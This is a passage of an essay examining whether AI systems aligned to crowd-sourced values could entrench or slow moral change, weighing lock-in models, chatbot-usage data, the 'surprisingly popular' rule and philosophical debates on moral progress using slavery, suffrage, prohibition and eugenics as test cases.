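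### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of the loop. It starts with a mathematical model in which one AI and *N* − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking noisy but unbiased measurements. In every round, the AI combines everyone's current beliefs and broadcasts the result, and each person combines the broadcast with their own measurements. The people mistakenly treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier beliefs.

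Two numbers describe how much weight each side gives the other. The AI discounts each person's confidence by a factor λ₁, and each person discounts the AI's by λ₂. Each time beliefs travel from the people to the AI and back, the confidence attached to them is multiplied by

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If the product is 0.9, an old belief has less than 1% of its original weight after fifty trips around the loop, and new measurements gradually lead everyone to the truth. If the product is 1.1, the old belief has 117 times its original weight by then. New measurements have too little effect to correct it, because they only add to people's confidence while the loop multiplies it. The group becomes certain of whatever its early measurements happened to suggest. In all 15 of the researchers' numerical runs at 1.1, the group settled on a false answer.

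With one AI and a hundred people, the product exceeds 1 when both discount factors exceed 0.1, which is a low level of trust. But applying the formula to hundreds of millions of chatbot users does not show that lock-in is inevitable. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and an AI's independent sources of knowledge counteract the loop.

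The people in this model would have found the truth without the AI because their measurements were unbiased. Many free adults in 1780 had grown up with teaching about slavery that was all biased in the same direction, and a crowd like that can settle on an error without any AI. The model therefore addresses only the second claim. It shows how a loop could stop a society from learning something it would otherwise have learned, as Britain was perhaps about to do with the slave trade in the 1780s.

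The researchers then simulated the loop in words. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play a hundred people with opinions taken from an online debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played a trusted authority that summarised everyone's opinions and reported back. On all four subjects, the opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one subject, the average began near the middle and finished around 0.9.

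This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every simulated person was the same language model, instructed to consult the authority and update, and none received any new evidence about the subject. One would expect agreement in those conditions. The drift to extreme positions is more interesting, but it may reflect how GPT-4.1-Nano summarises opinions.

### What chatbot users did

The real-world evidence in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT through another website in 2023 and 2024. It holds about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users, and Qiu and colleagues removed about 98,000 that looked mass-produced. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages because they could not observe anyone's beliefs.

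To do this, they sorted 5.4 million concepts into a tree, in which small clusters of similar concepts belong to larger, more general ones. They then measured the size of the smallest cluster containing two concepts picked at random from users' messages. The score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 would mean that a typical pair belongs to a cluster of about a thousand. The main analysis covered only concepts about morality, politics or religion.

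Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers also examined what happened when the website switched to a newer version of either model, reasoning that the new version had learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could examine. On other measures, the results for the last switch were unclear. Among the most active 1% of users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not.

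The abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops in diversity", which is a confident summary of mixed results. Qiu and colleagues are more careful later, calling the evidence preliminary and saying they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its training data, and might simply attract different uses. Variety of subjects is also a weak proxy for variety of opinion. A thousand people who ask only about abortion would score low on diversity even if they disagreed completely.

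Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, later studied part of the same data and found another reason why messages might become less varied. The 7,955 users they followed tended to settle into habitual ways of phrasing requests within a handful of conversations. This would happen even if no developer trained a model on users' messages. When people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment with their phrasing again. That doesn't contradict the earlier study, because Zhu and colleagues looked mainly at wording and at a move between two different models. But it shows that a new model can make messages more varied as well as less.

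*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated group discussions and found that a neutral chatbot had more influence on groups of similar people than on mixed groups, perhaps because it brought in a view that the similar people rarely heard. A crowd of slaveholders might therefore be unusually open to influence from a chatbot that did not share their views, but a chatbot trained on their own ratings could not offer them an unfamiliar view.

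### How far an AI could slow moral change

An AI could also slow moral change without stopping it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose circumstances keep changing and whose values have to catch up. Each person has an assistant that has learned what they used to value and pulls them back towards it. If the most suitable values change at a steady speed *v*, people's actual values trail behind by

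lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Here *w* is how quickly people learn from their circumstances, α is how strongly the assistant influences them, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of their values. Without an assistant, α is zero and the lag is *v*/*w*. At the model's standard settings, α and λ are equal, so the assistant doubles the lag. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, the lag is eleven times as long as with no assistant.

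The delay grows if institutions also follow public opinion. People with outdated values then support outdated laws, and those laws give them less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. If institutions adjust to the public as quickly as people learn, society changes at half its potential speed without assistants, a third with the standard assistants and a twelfth with the slow ones.

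People in the model have little reason to abandon a backward-looking assistant. They use it less only when its values differ from theirs, and its influence keeps their values close to its own. In one simulation where circumstances changed suddenly, people with strongly influential assistants ended up with outdated values and kept using the assistants heavily.

These figures are not based on human data, and the model does not assess which values are right. It treats the values that work best in current conditions as the most suitable. A white Virginian in 1832 might have got on best with his neighbours by defending slavery, and in the model he would then have had no lag. The equations describe how fast values change, so they bear on lock-in only where change would be an improvement.

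### Repeating the survey

The most obvious protection is to survey people again every few years and retrain the AI, which raises λ in the equation for the lag. As λ becomes very large, the lag shrinks to *v*/*w*, its value with no AI. Frequent surveys can therefore remove the delay that the AI adds, but they can't make the AI wiser than the people surveyed. A developer who had repeated Gallup's question every year from 1958 would have got the same majority answer for more than thirty years. Tomašev and colleagues add that very rapid updating could make values swing back and forth.

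Another problem with repeating a survey is that people can give answers they learned from the AI. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) reports some success with a similar problem. The researchers trained language models to give less weight to reports that only repeat earlier ones. In a three-round simulation of the feedback loop, various measures of drift and error fell by between 65% and 91% on average. But the researchers knew where each report in the simulation came from. When someone tells a surveyor that kindness to slaves is the wisest course, nobody can say how much of that view came from a chatbot, perhaps not even that person. Researchers could compare people who rarely use AI with people who use it daily, although the two groups will differ in other ways and the first may become hard to find.

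### Keeping minority values and proposing new ones

A moral graph keeps every value that participants submit, including the ones that lose, which is an advantage over a poll that publishes only the winning answer. If an abolitionist had submitted a value in 1780, people could still have asked about it again in 1800. Klingefjord and colleagues report that they had to drop an arrow because of disagreement only about 4% of the time.

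But keeping a value on file does not bring it to anyone's attention. A chatbot trained on the highest-ranking value would never mention the abolitionist's card, and in the reconstruction, dropping the contested arrow left kind mastery ranked highest. A developer could have the chatbot tell users about losing values, but it would have to choose among many, most of which would presumably deserve to lose, and the graph doesn't show which few later generations will admire.

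Masley would prefer communities with very different outlooks to have their own AI models. Abolitionists would then have had a model that reflected their views, but so would slaveholders. Qiu and colleagues point out that personalising a model replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In the simulation of group discussion, the most influential chatbots were those that tailored their agreement or disagreement to each person's profile. Separate models protect a minority's values from the majority, but they also make the majority less likely to hear those values.

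Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a future AI far more capable than people could propose new values and new arrows, which people would then check. Their main evidence is that participants in the trial accepted other people's judgement that some values were wiser than their own. If people can recognise a wiser value they did not think of, an AI might lead them beyond the opinions of their time.

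But the people checking would still be people of their time. If only 10% of free raters would accept the arrow from kind mastery to liberty, they would nearly always reject it when an AI proposed it. The AI could then write another story and try again. If each story persuades 40% of the crowd and 15 new raters check each attempt, one story wins a majority about 21% of the time, but at least one of ten stories does about 91% of the time. Repeated attempts would work just as well for a story in which a man gives up on emancipation and settles for kindness. Developers could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and testing every proposed arrow in both directions, but then the crowd's existing opinion would again decide most of the results.

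### The surprisingly popular answer

Another way to get a better answer from a mistaken crowd is to ask people both what they think and what they expect others to say. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more common than people predicted. They call it the "surprisingly popular" answer.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect many others to get it wrong. Almost everyone therefore predicts few noes, and the actual number is higher than predicted.

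The same calculation could be run on the story of the kind master. Imagine that 40 out of 100 raters say he grew wiser by freeing his slaves, and 60 say he did not. Those who said yes predict, on average, that 35% of the crowd will agree with them. Those who said no predict that 20% will say yes. The average prediction is

(40 × 35% + 60 × 20%) / 100 = 26%

The actual share is 40%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular and wins, although most of the raters said no.

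The rule can help a moral minority only if people underestimate how many others share its view, which does happen. The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman reported in 1975 that most white American adults in 1968 had overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. Many opponents of segregation presumably kept quiet because they thought they were more isolated than they were. In such a crowd, opposition to segregation would have been surprisingly popular.

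By 1968, though, only a minority of white adults still wanted strict segregation, so a simple majority vote would have rejected it too. The rule would have changed the result only earlier, when perhaps 55% supported segregation and people believed that 75% did. If people misjudged each other as badly then as they did in 1968, the rule could have detected the change in opinion some years before a majority vote would have.

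The rule is much less dependable for a very small minority. Only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958. The rule would have favoured approval if people had guessed 3% on average, but not if they had guessed 5%. A vocal minority may also seem larger than it is. If 10% of a crowd had supported abolition, but everyone talked about the abolitionists and guessed 12%, the rule would have counted against them.

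The larger difficulty is that the rule was designed for questions on which some people have better information than others. Someone who knows the capital of Pennsylvania can usually explain why other people get it wrong, so accurately predicting their answers is a sign of knowledge. When an abolitionist correctly predicts that most of his neighbours will disagree with him, he shows only that he knows their opinions. People also hide views they are right to be ashamed of. If many people privately approved of cruelty and admitted it only in an anonymous survey, approval of cruelty would also be surprisingly popular, and the rule would select it.

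The rule would also be hard to use twice on the same question. Once researchers publish the first results, or a chatbot starts telling people what most others think, people will predict others' answers more accurately. If everyone predicted exactly what share of people would give each answer, no answer would be more popular than expected, so the rule could not select one.

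## Is it fair to test a method on minorities that later won?

Abolition and women's suffrage are natural examples for the historical test because most people now accept them, but that also makes them a biased sample. A method that endorsed every minority view would have endorsed abolition and votes for women in 1780, and so passed the test perfectly. It would also have endorsed every minority proposal to convert people by force, but those mistakes don't affect its score.

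In *Are social elite moral experts* (2016), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel similarly suggests that intellectuals may reject the norms of their time in all directions, good and bad, because questioning norms is part of being an intellectual. Later generations remember the intellectuals they agree with and forget those who called for eugenics, more colonies or forced conversion, which makes intellectuals as a group seem ahead of their time. Schwitzgebel has no data for this and offers it only as a possibility. But if he is right, a fair test also needs to include minority causes that later generations rejected.

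### Three causes that did not last

Eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, some of them by force. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and some thirty American states eventually passed one. Most of the laws targeted people in institutions whom officials called insane or feeble-minded. Scientists, doctors and many progressive reformers supported them, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. Surgeons sterilised tens of thousands of people before the states abandoned the practice, mostly by the end of the 1970s.

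Some of the same people also supported causes we now admire. Emily Murphy, a Canadian magistrate and suffragist, campaigned for sterilisation in Alberta, which passed a law in 1928 and kept it until 1972. Anyone who trusted Murphy because she was right about votes for women would have had a reason to trust her about sterilisation too.

Alcohol prohibition had even closer ties to women's suffrage. Its supporters included many Protestant churches, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the Anti-Saloon League, who blamed drink for poverty and violence against wives and children. The Prohibition Party never won much more than 2% of the presidential vote. Yet a constitutional amendment banned the making and sale of alcoholic drinks from January 1920, seven months before another gave American women the vote nationally. The country repealed prohibition in December 1933, after years of smuggling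 and gang violence, when the government was short of tax revenue.

An American who devised the historical test in 1925 might have chosen prohibition as a model example of a moral minority that had won.

The defenders of slavery also had a new doctrine. In *Speech on Abolition Petitions*, delivered to the Senate on 6 February 1837, John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former vice president, said that slavery in the South was "instead of an evil, a good—a positive good". According to the editor's introduction, the country's founders would not have recognised this idea, but it became typical of the next generation of Southerners. The historian Tise argues that as late as the 1830s most slaveowners would have called slavery an evil to remove as soon as possible. If so, the belief that slavery was good began as a minority position even among slaveowners.

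Historians disagree about how new the proslavery doctrine was. Tise traces American proslavery thought to conservative New England and says ministers carried it south. *The Proslavery Argument in the Early Republic, 1790-1830* describes Southerners in 1790 as mostly silent or apologetic about slavery, but finds that by 1830 slavery's defenders had combined scattered arguments into a fairly complete case. According to Salem Press, scholars once treated Thomas Dew's attack on Virginia's emancipation plans as the start of the new proslavery writing, but later historians have seen it as a culmination of earlier work. The arguments were therefore older than the 1830s, and the main change was that more Southerners believed them and used them with more confidence.

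The interview in moral graph elicitation turns political demands into personal values, so participants would not have rated any of these causes by name. Prohibition might have become a card about staying sober for the sake of one's family. Most people today would still say that a drunkard who stopped drinking had grown wiser, so endorsing that card would not count as a mistake. Compulsory sterilisation might have become a card about the health of future generations, which sounds equally harmless.

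Most of Calhoun's doctrine, by contrast, would remain on the card. He argued that slavery was good for the people enslaved, citing the kind attention he said their owners gave them in sickness and old age. That is very close to the "kind mastery" card in the reconstruction. To count false endorsements, researchers would therefore have to look at what a chatbot following each card would advise, because the card's title may not show it.

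### Counting both kinds of mistake

Suppose historians collected 100 minority causes from one century and found that most people now accept 10 of them. If a method endorses 60% of those 10 and 20% of the other 90, it endorses 6 causes that later won and 18 that did not, so only 25% of its endorsements went to winning causes. The usual historical test would produce the 60% figure but not the 25%.

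If *b* is the share of causes that later win, *h* is the share of these that the method endorses, and *f* is the share of the others that it endorses, then

share of endorsements vindicated = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The method's approval is still evidence for a cause, since a cause picked at random would have had only a 10% chance of vindication. Approval multiplies the odds of vindication by *h*/*f*, which is 3 here, raising them from 1:9 to 1:3. But the result also depends on how rare good causes are. If only one cause in a hundred later won, about 3% of the same method's endorsements would be vindicated.

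The table compares it with some other methods on the same 100 causes.

| Method | Vindicated causes endorsed, out of 10 | Rejected causes endorsed, out of 90 | Share of endorsements vindicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses everything | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| The method in the example | 6 | 18 | 25% |
| A more cautious method | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Endorses one cause in five at random | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Endorses nothing | 0 | 0 | None to count |

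A test that counts only the vindicated causes would rank the methods in this order, with indiscriminate approval at the top. The more cautious method misses two more vindicated causes than the method in the example but makes nine fewer false endorsements. It is therefore the worse choice only if missing a cause like abolition is more than four and a half times as bad as endorsing one like compulsory sterilisation.

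Nobody appears to have measured the real base rate, which would require a list of causes chosen without regard to how they turned out. Historians could make one from the House of Commons' records of public petitions by taking every cause that people petitioned for in the 1840s, then find out what became of each. The list would still favour causes whose supporters could organise.

A moral graph would probably make few false endorsements of small causes, because a view that few raters share will rarely get an arrow, whether it is good or bad. A low *f* is therefore no sign of good judgement, because *h* is low for the same reason. The protection disappears once a bad cause becomes popular. White raters in the slave states would have been much more likely to endorse Calhoun's doctrine in 1860 than in 1820.

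### Mill on truths that disappeared

Even a complete list of petitions would omit causes whose supporters never got as far as petitioning. Some of those causes may have been good. In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that truth does not always survive persecution. He says rulers have often suppressed true opinions, and even an opinion that eventually returns "may be thrown back for centuries".

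Mill's examples are religious. He writes that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. Even after Luther, persecution succeeded wherever rulers kept it up, as in Spain and Italy. It failed only where the heretics were too numerous to persecute effectively. Mill thinks a true opinion's one real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it, until it reappears at a time when it can grow strong enough to resist.

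This could be slow. In a hypothetical case where people rediscover a truth every fifty years and each rediscovery has a 10% chance of lasting, the truth has about a 65% chance of establishing itself within 500 years. A historian looking back at that point would still find about a third of such truths among the failures.

This can happen without governments punishing anyone. Mill thought the English of his day rarely prosecuted people for their opinions, but made unpopular opinions so risky to admit that people hid them. Such opinions then "smoulder" in small circles without becoming public causes. Calhoun similarly wanted to keep abolition out of Congress's debates. He urged the Senate to refuse to receive petitions against slavery, because he thought debating even the most unquestionable right could make it doubtful.

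Suppose that 10 of the 90 rejected causes in the example were right after all, and that the method endorsed 20% of them, as it did the other rejected causes. Then 8 of its 24 endorsements were right, which is 33% instead of 25%. But there were 20 good causes in total, and the method found only 8 of them, which is 40% instead of 60%. Counting only the good causes that later won can therefore make a method seem better at finding good causes than it is.

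Mill also gives us a reason to be wary of relying on unusually wise raters. He describes the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius as tender-hearted, dutiful and perhaps the most enlightened man of his time. Marcus still persecuted the Christians, because he sincerely believed their religion would break up society. But Mill's examples work only if we already agree with him about which opinions were true.

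### Using popularity to convict popularity

The historical test has the same difficulty, because "vindicated" in the arithmetic above means only that most people now agree with a cause. The test uses today's majority to show that we shouldn't trust the majority of 1780. But today's agreement can show that the abolitionists were right only if majorities are a good guide to right and wrong, and in that case it is hard to see why a method shouldn't follow them.

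Part of this objection can be answered without saying who was right. Suppose most free Americans in 1780 would have called the kind master unwise for freeing his slaves, and most Americans today would call him wise. If the question has one correct answer, at least one of these majorities is wrong, so a method that followed the majority would have made a serious mistake in at least one of the two periods.

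This argument doesn't assume that today's majority is right, but it also doesn't show which period was wrong. To say that the mistake was made in 1780, we need a reason other than how many people now think so.

### Huemer's case from convergence

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the change in opinion is itself evidence. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he defends moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true and that we can know some of them. He points out that attitudes to slavery, torture, war, colonisation, racial segregation and women's suffrage have all changed in the same direction. Each change fits an outlook he calls liberal, which recognises people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion.

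Huemer argues that the rival explanations fail. Biological evolution is much too slow to explain why open racism became unacceptable within a few decades. Separate historical causes might explain why one country freed its slaves or let women vote, but it would be a strange coincidence if they had pushed so many countries the same way on so many questions. He compares the pattern to science, where societies began with very different beliefs about the Earth and gradually came to agree as they learned more.

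He also proposes how it could have happened. In any society some people are slightly less biased than their neighbours, though they rarely see the whole truth, because it is hard to move far from one's own culture. The philosopher John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once reformers like him had persuaded society to accept a small change, the next generation could make another. If moral beliefs tend to improve in this way, Huemer argues, the injustice of slavery made its abolition likely.

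Scott Alexander objects to this argument in *Contra Huemer On Morals*, where one of two invented characters points out that important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria now wear ties, which doesn't make ties objectively correct. Countries copied ties from one another, and they copied political values too. India's parliamentary democracy has a good deal to do with British rule, so we can't count India and Britain as two independent discoveries.

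The same character says that European countries spent some five centuries acquiring colonies before they began to give them up. A Huemer living in 1750 could have concluded from that trend that colonialism was morally right. Huemer can answer that colonialism never belonged to a wider set of changes as coherent as the liberal ones. But a European in 1750 might well have seen colonies, Christian missions and trade as parts of a single civilising project.

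Alexander's other main objection is that growing wealth could explain the trend. He suggests that Northern states found it easy to condemn slavery because they couldn't grow cotton, just as rich people find it easy not to shoplift because they would gain little by it. He draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who reports in *Testing Moral Progress* that countries' values tend to change in this direction as they grow richer. Huemer had answered a similar idea by saying that the rich aristocrats of the past were not at all liberal. This doesn't refute Hanson's claim, which is about the wealth of whole societies, and Hanson says that the people who hold these values are no richer on average than their compatriots.

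Hanson adds that people who learn rationally should not change their minds in a predictable direction. If you expect more evidence to make you oppose slavery, you should already oppose it more than you do. Steady movement towards liberal values over centuries therefore doesn't look like rational learning. This is a good objection to a theory of ideally rational learners, but the people in Huemer's theory are held back by their culture and can change their views only a little at a time, which would produce a steady trend.

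Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the historical record fits anti-realism better, and *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that realists still need to show that people came to agree for the right reasons. The rejected causes are also awkward for Huemer, who finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. White Southerners became more committed to slavery for a generation, and many American states became more willing to operate on people against their will. He could treat these as temporary setbacks in a trend that took centuries, but a method that surveys people today could give the wrong answer if used during a thirty-year setback.

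If Huemer is right, the test can show that the crowd of 1780 was wrong, because today's agreement is evidence about slavery, not just a newer opinion. But the test would then be weaker evidence against using a crowd now, since he thinks current practices are reliably better than past ones. His theory also suggests asking raters about small steps. People who would reject the whole change from treating enslaved people kindly to freeing them might accept each step, and PageRank can follow a chain of steps.

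### Progress as the removal of an error

Another answer is to look at why people changed their minds, and to count a change as progress if it removed a bias or factual mistake that we can identify, whatever the majority now thinks. Power is one source of such bias, on Anderson's account. *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (Buchanan and Powell, 2016) describes another, arguing that people who grow up with signs that outsiders are a threat tend to develop moralities that exclude them. If those signs were misleading, a person who dropped the resulting hostility would have corrected an error.

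Abolition does well by this standard because it rejected a view that owed much to self-interest and to ignoring enslaved people, and Calhoun's doctrine does badly for the same reason.

Compulsory sterilisation depended on a mistaken belief that complicated troubles such as poverty and crime were simple inherited defects. A witness described the baby daughter of Carrie Buck, the woman in the 1927 case, as not quite normal, but the girl later made her school's honour roll. Prohibition is harder to classify, because its repeal showed that the ban was difficult to enforce but did not show that its supporters were wrong about the harm drink does. A fair test might leave Prohibition out or score the law separately from the value of sobriety.

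This standard has a weakness, because each side accuses the other of bias. Calhoun called the abolitionists "blind fanatics", and eugenicists thought their critics were sentimental. A biased person can also be right. The standard is useful only where people who disagree about the moral question can still check facts such as who profited, who was not consulted and which predictions failed.

In *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?*, the philosopher Catherine Wilson defends the related view that one set of beliefs is better than another if moving to it would be learning and moving back would be a loss. She rejects the simple claim that slavery's wrongness is a timeless truth, but concludes that ancient slavery must have been wrong, since otherwise we would have learned nothing about slavery since then. A relativist would reply that whether we have learned anything is the point in dispute.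 Wilson's view is more persuasive when combined with evidence about how people learned, which she also asks for.

The historical test can show that a particular fault in the raters affects the result. If researchers found that a crowd with no enslaved members favoured kind mastery and that one including them favoured liberty, they would know to check whether today's raters profit from the practice they are judging and whether the people it affects are in the sample. These checks would be a specific way to act on Evan Williams's general warning about unrecognised wrongs, though they would not help with a bias that nobody has thought of.

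### If no period has authority over another

A relativist can reject both answers and say that no period's verdict has authority over another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes a crude version, in which someone who calls an act wrong is only reporting their own disapproval. An abolitionist and a slaveholder could then both be telling the truth about slavery, and would not really disagree. Most philosophers find this conclusion hard to accept, although other forms of relativism are meant to avoid it.

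Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013) gives a more modest reason for doubt. Our moral views depend on our genes, culture and experience, so we would hold different ones if we had grown up elsewhere. More reflection might not fix this, because the result could depend on what we read and in what order. The essay also points out that some moralities spread better than others, whatever their merits. For example, a group that requires all its members to be celibate is unlikely to last. A cause's later success may therefore show only that it suited the conditions that followed.

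For a relativist, the historical test can't show that a method was morally wrong to favour kind slaveholding in 1780. It can still show that a survey of free adults misrepresented the population of 1780, and that the method's advice depended on the year of the survey. A relativist building an AI to last for decades would also have to decide whether it should keep following the values of people who had died or adopt those of its current users.
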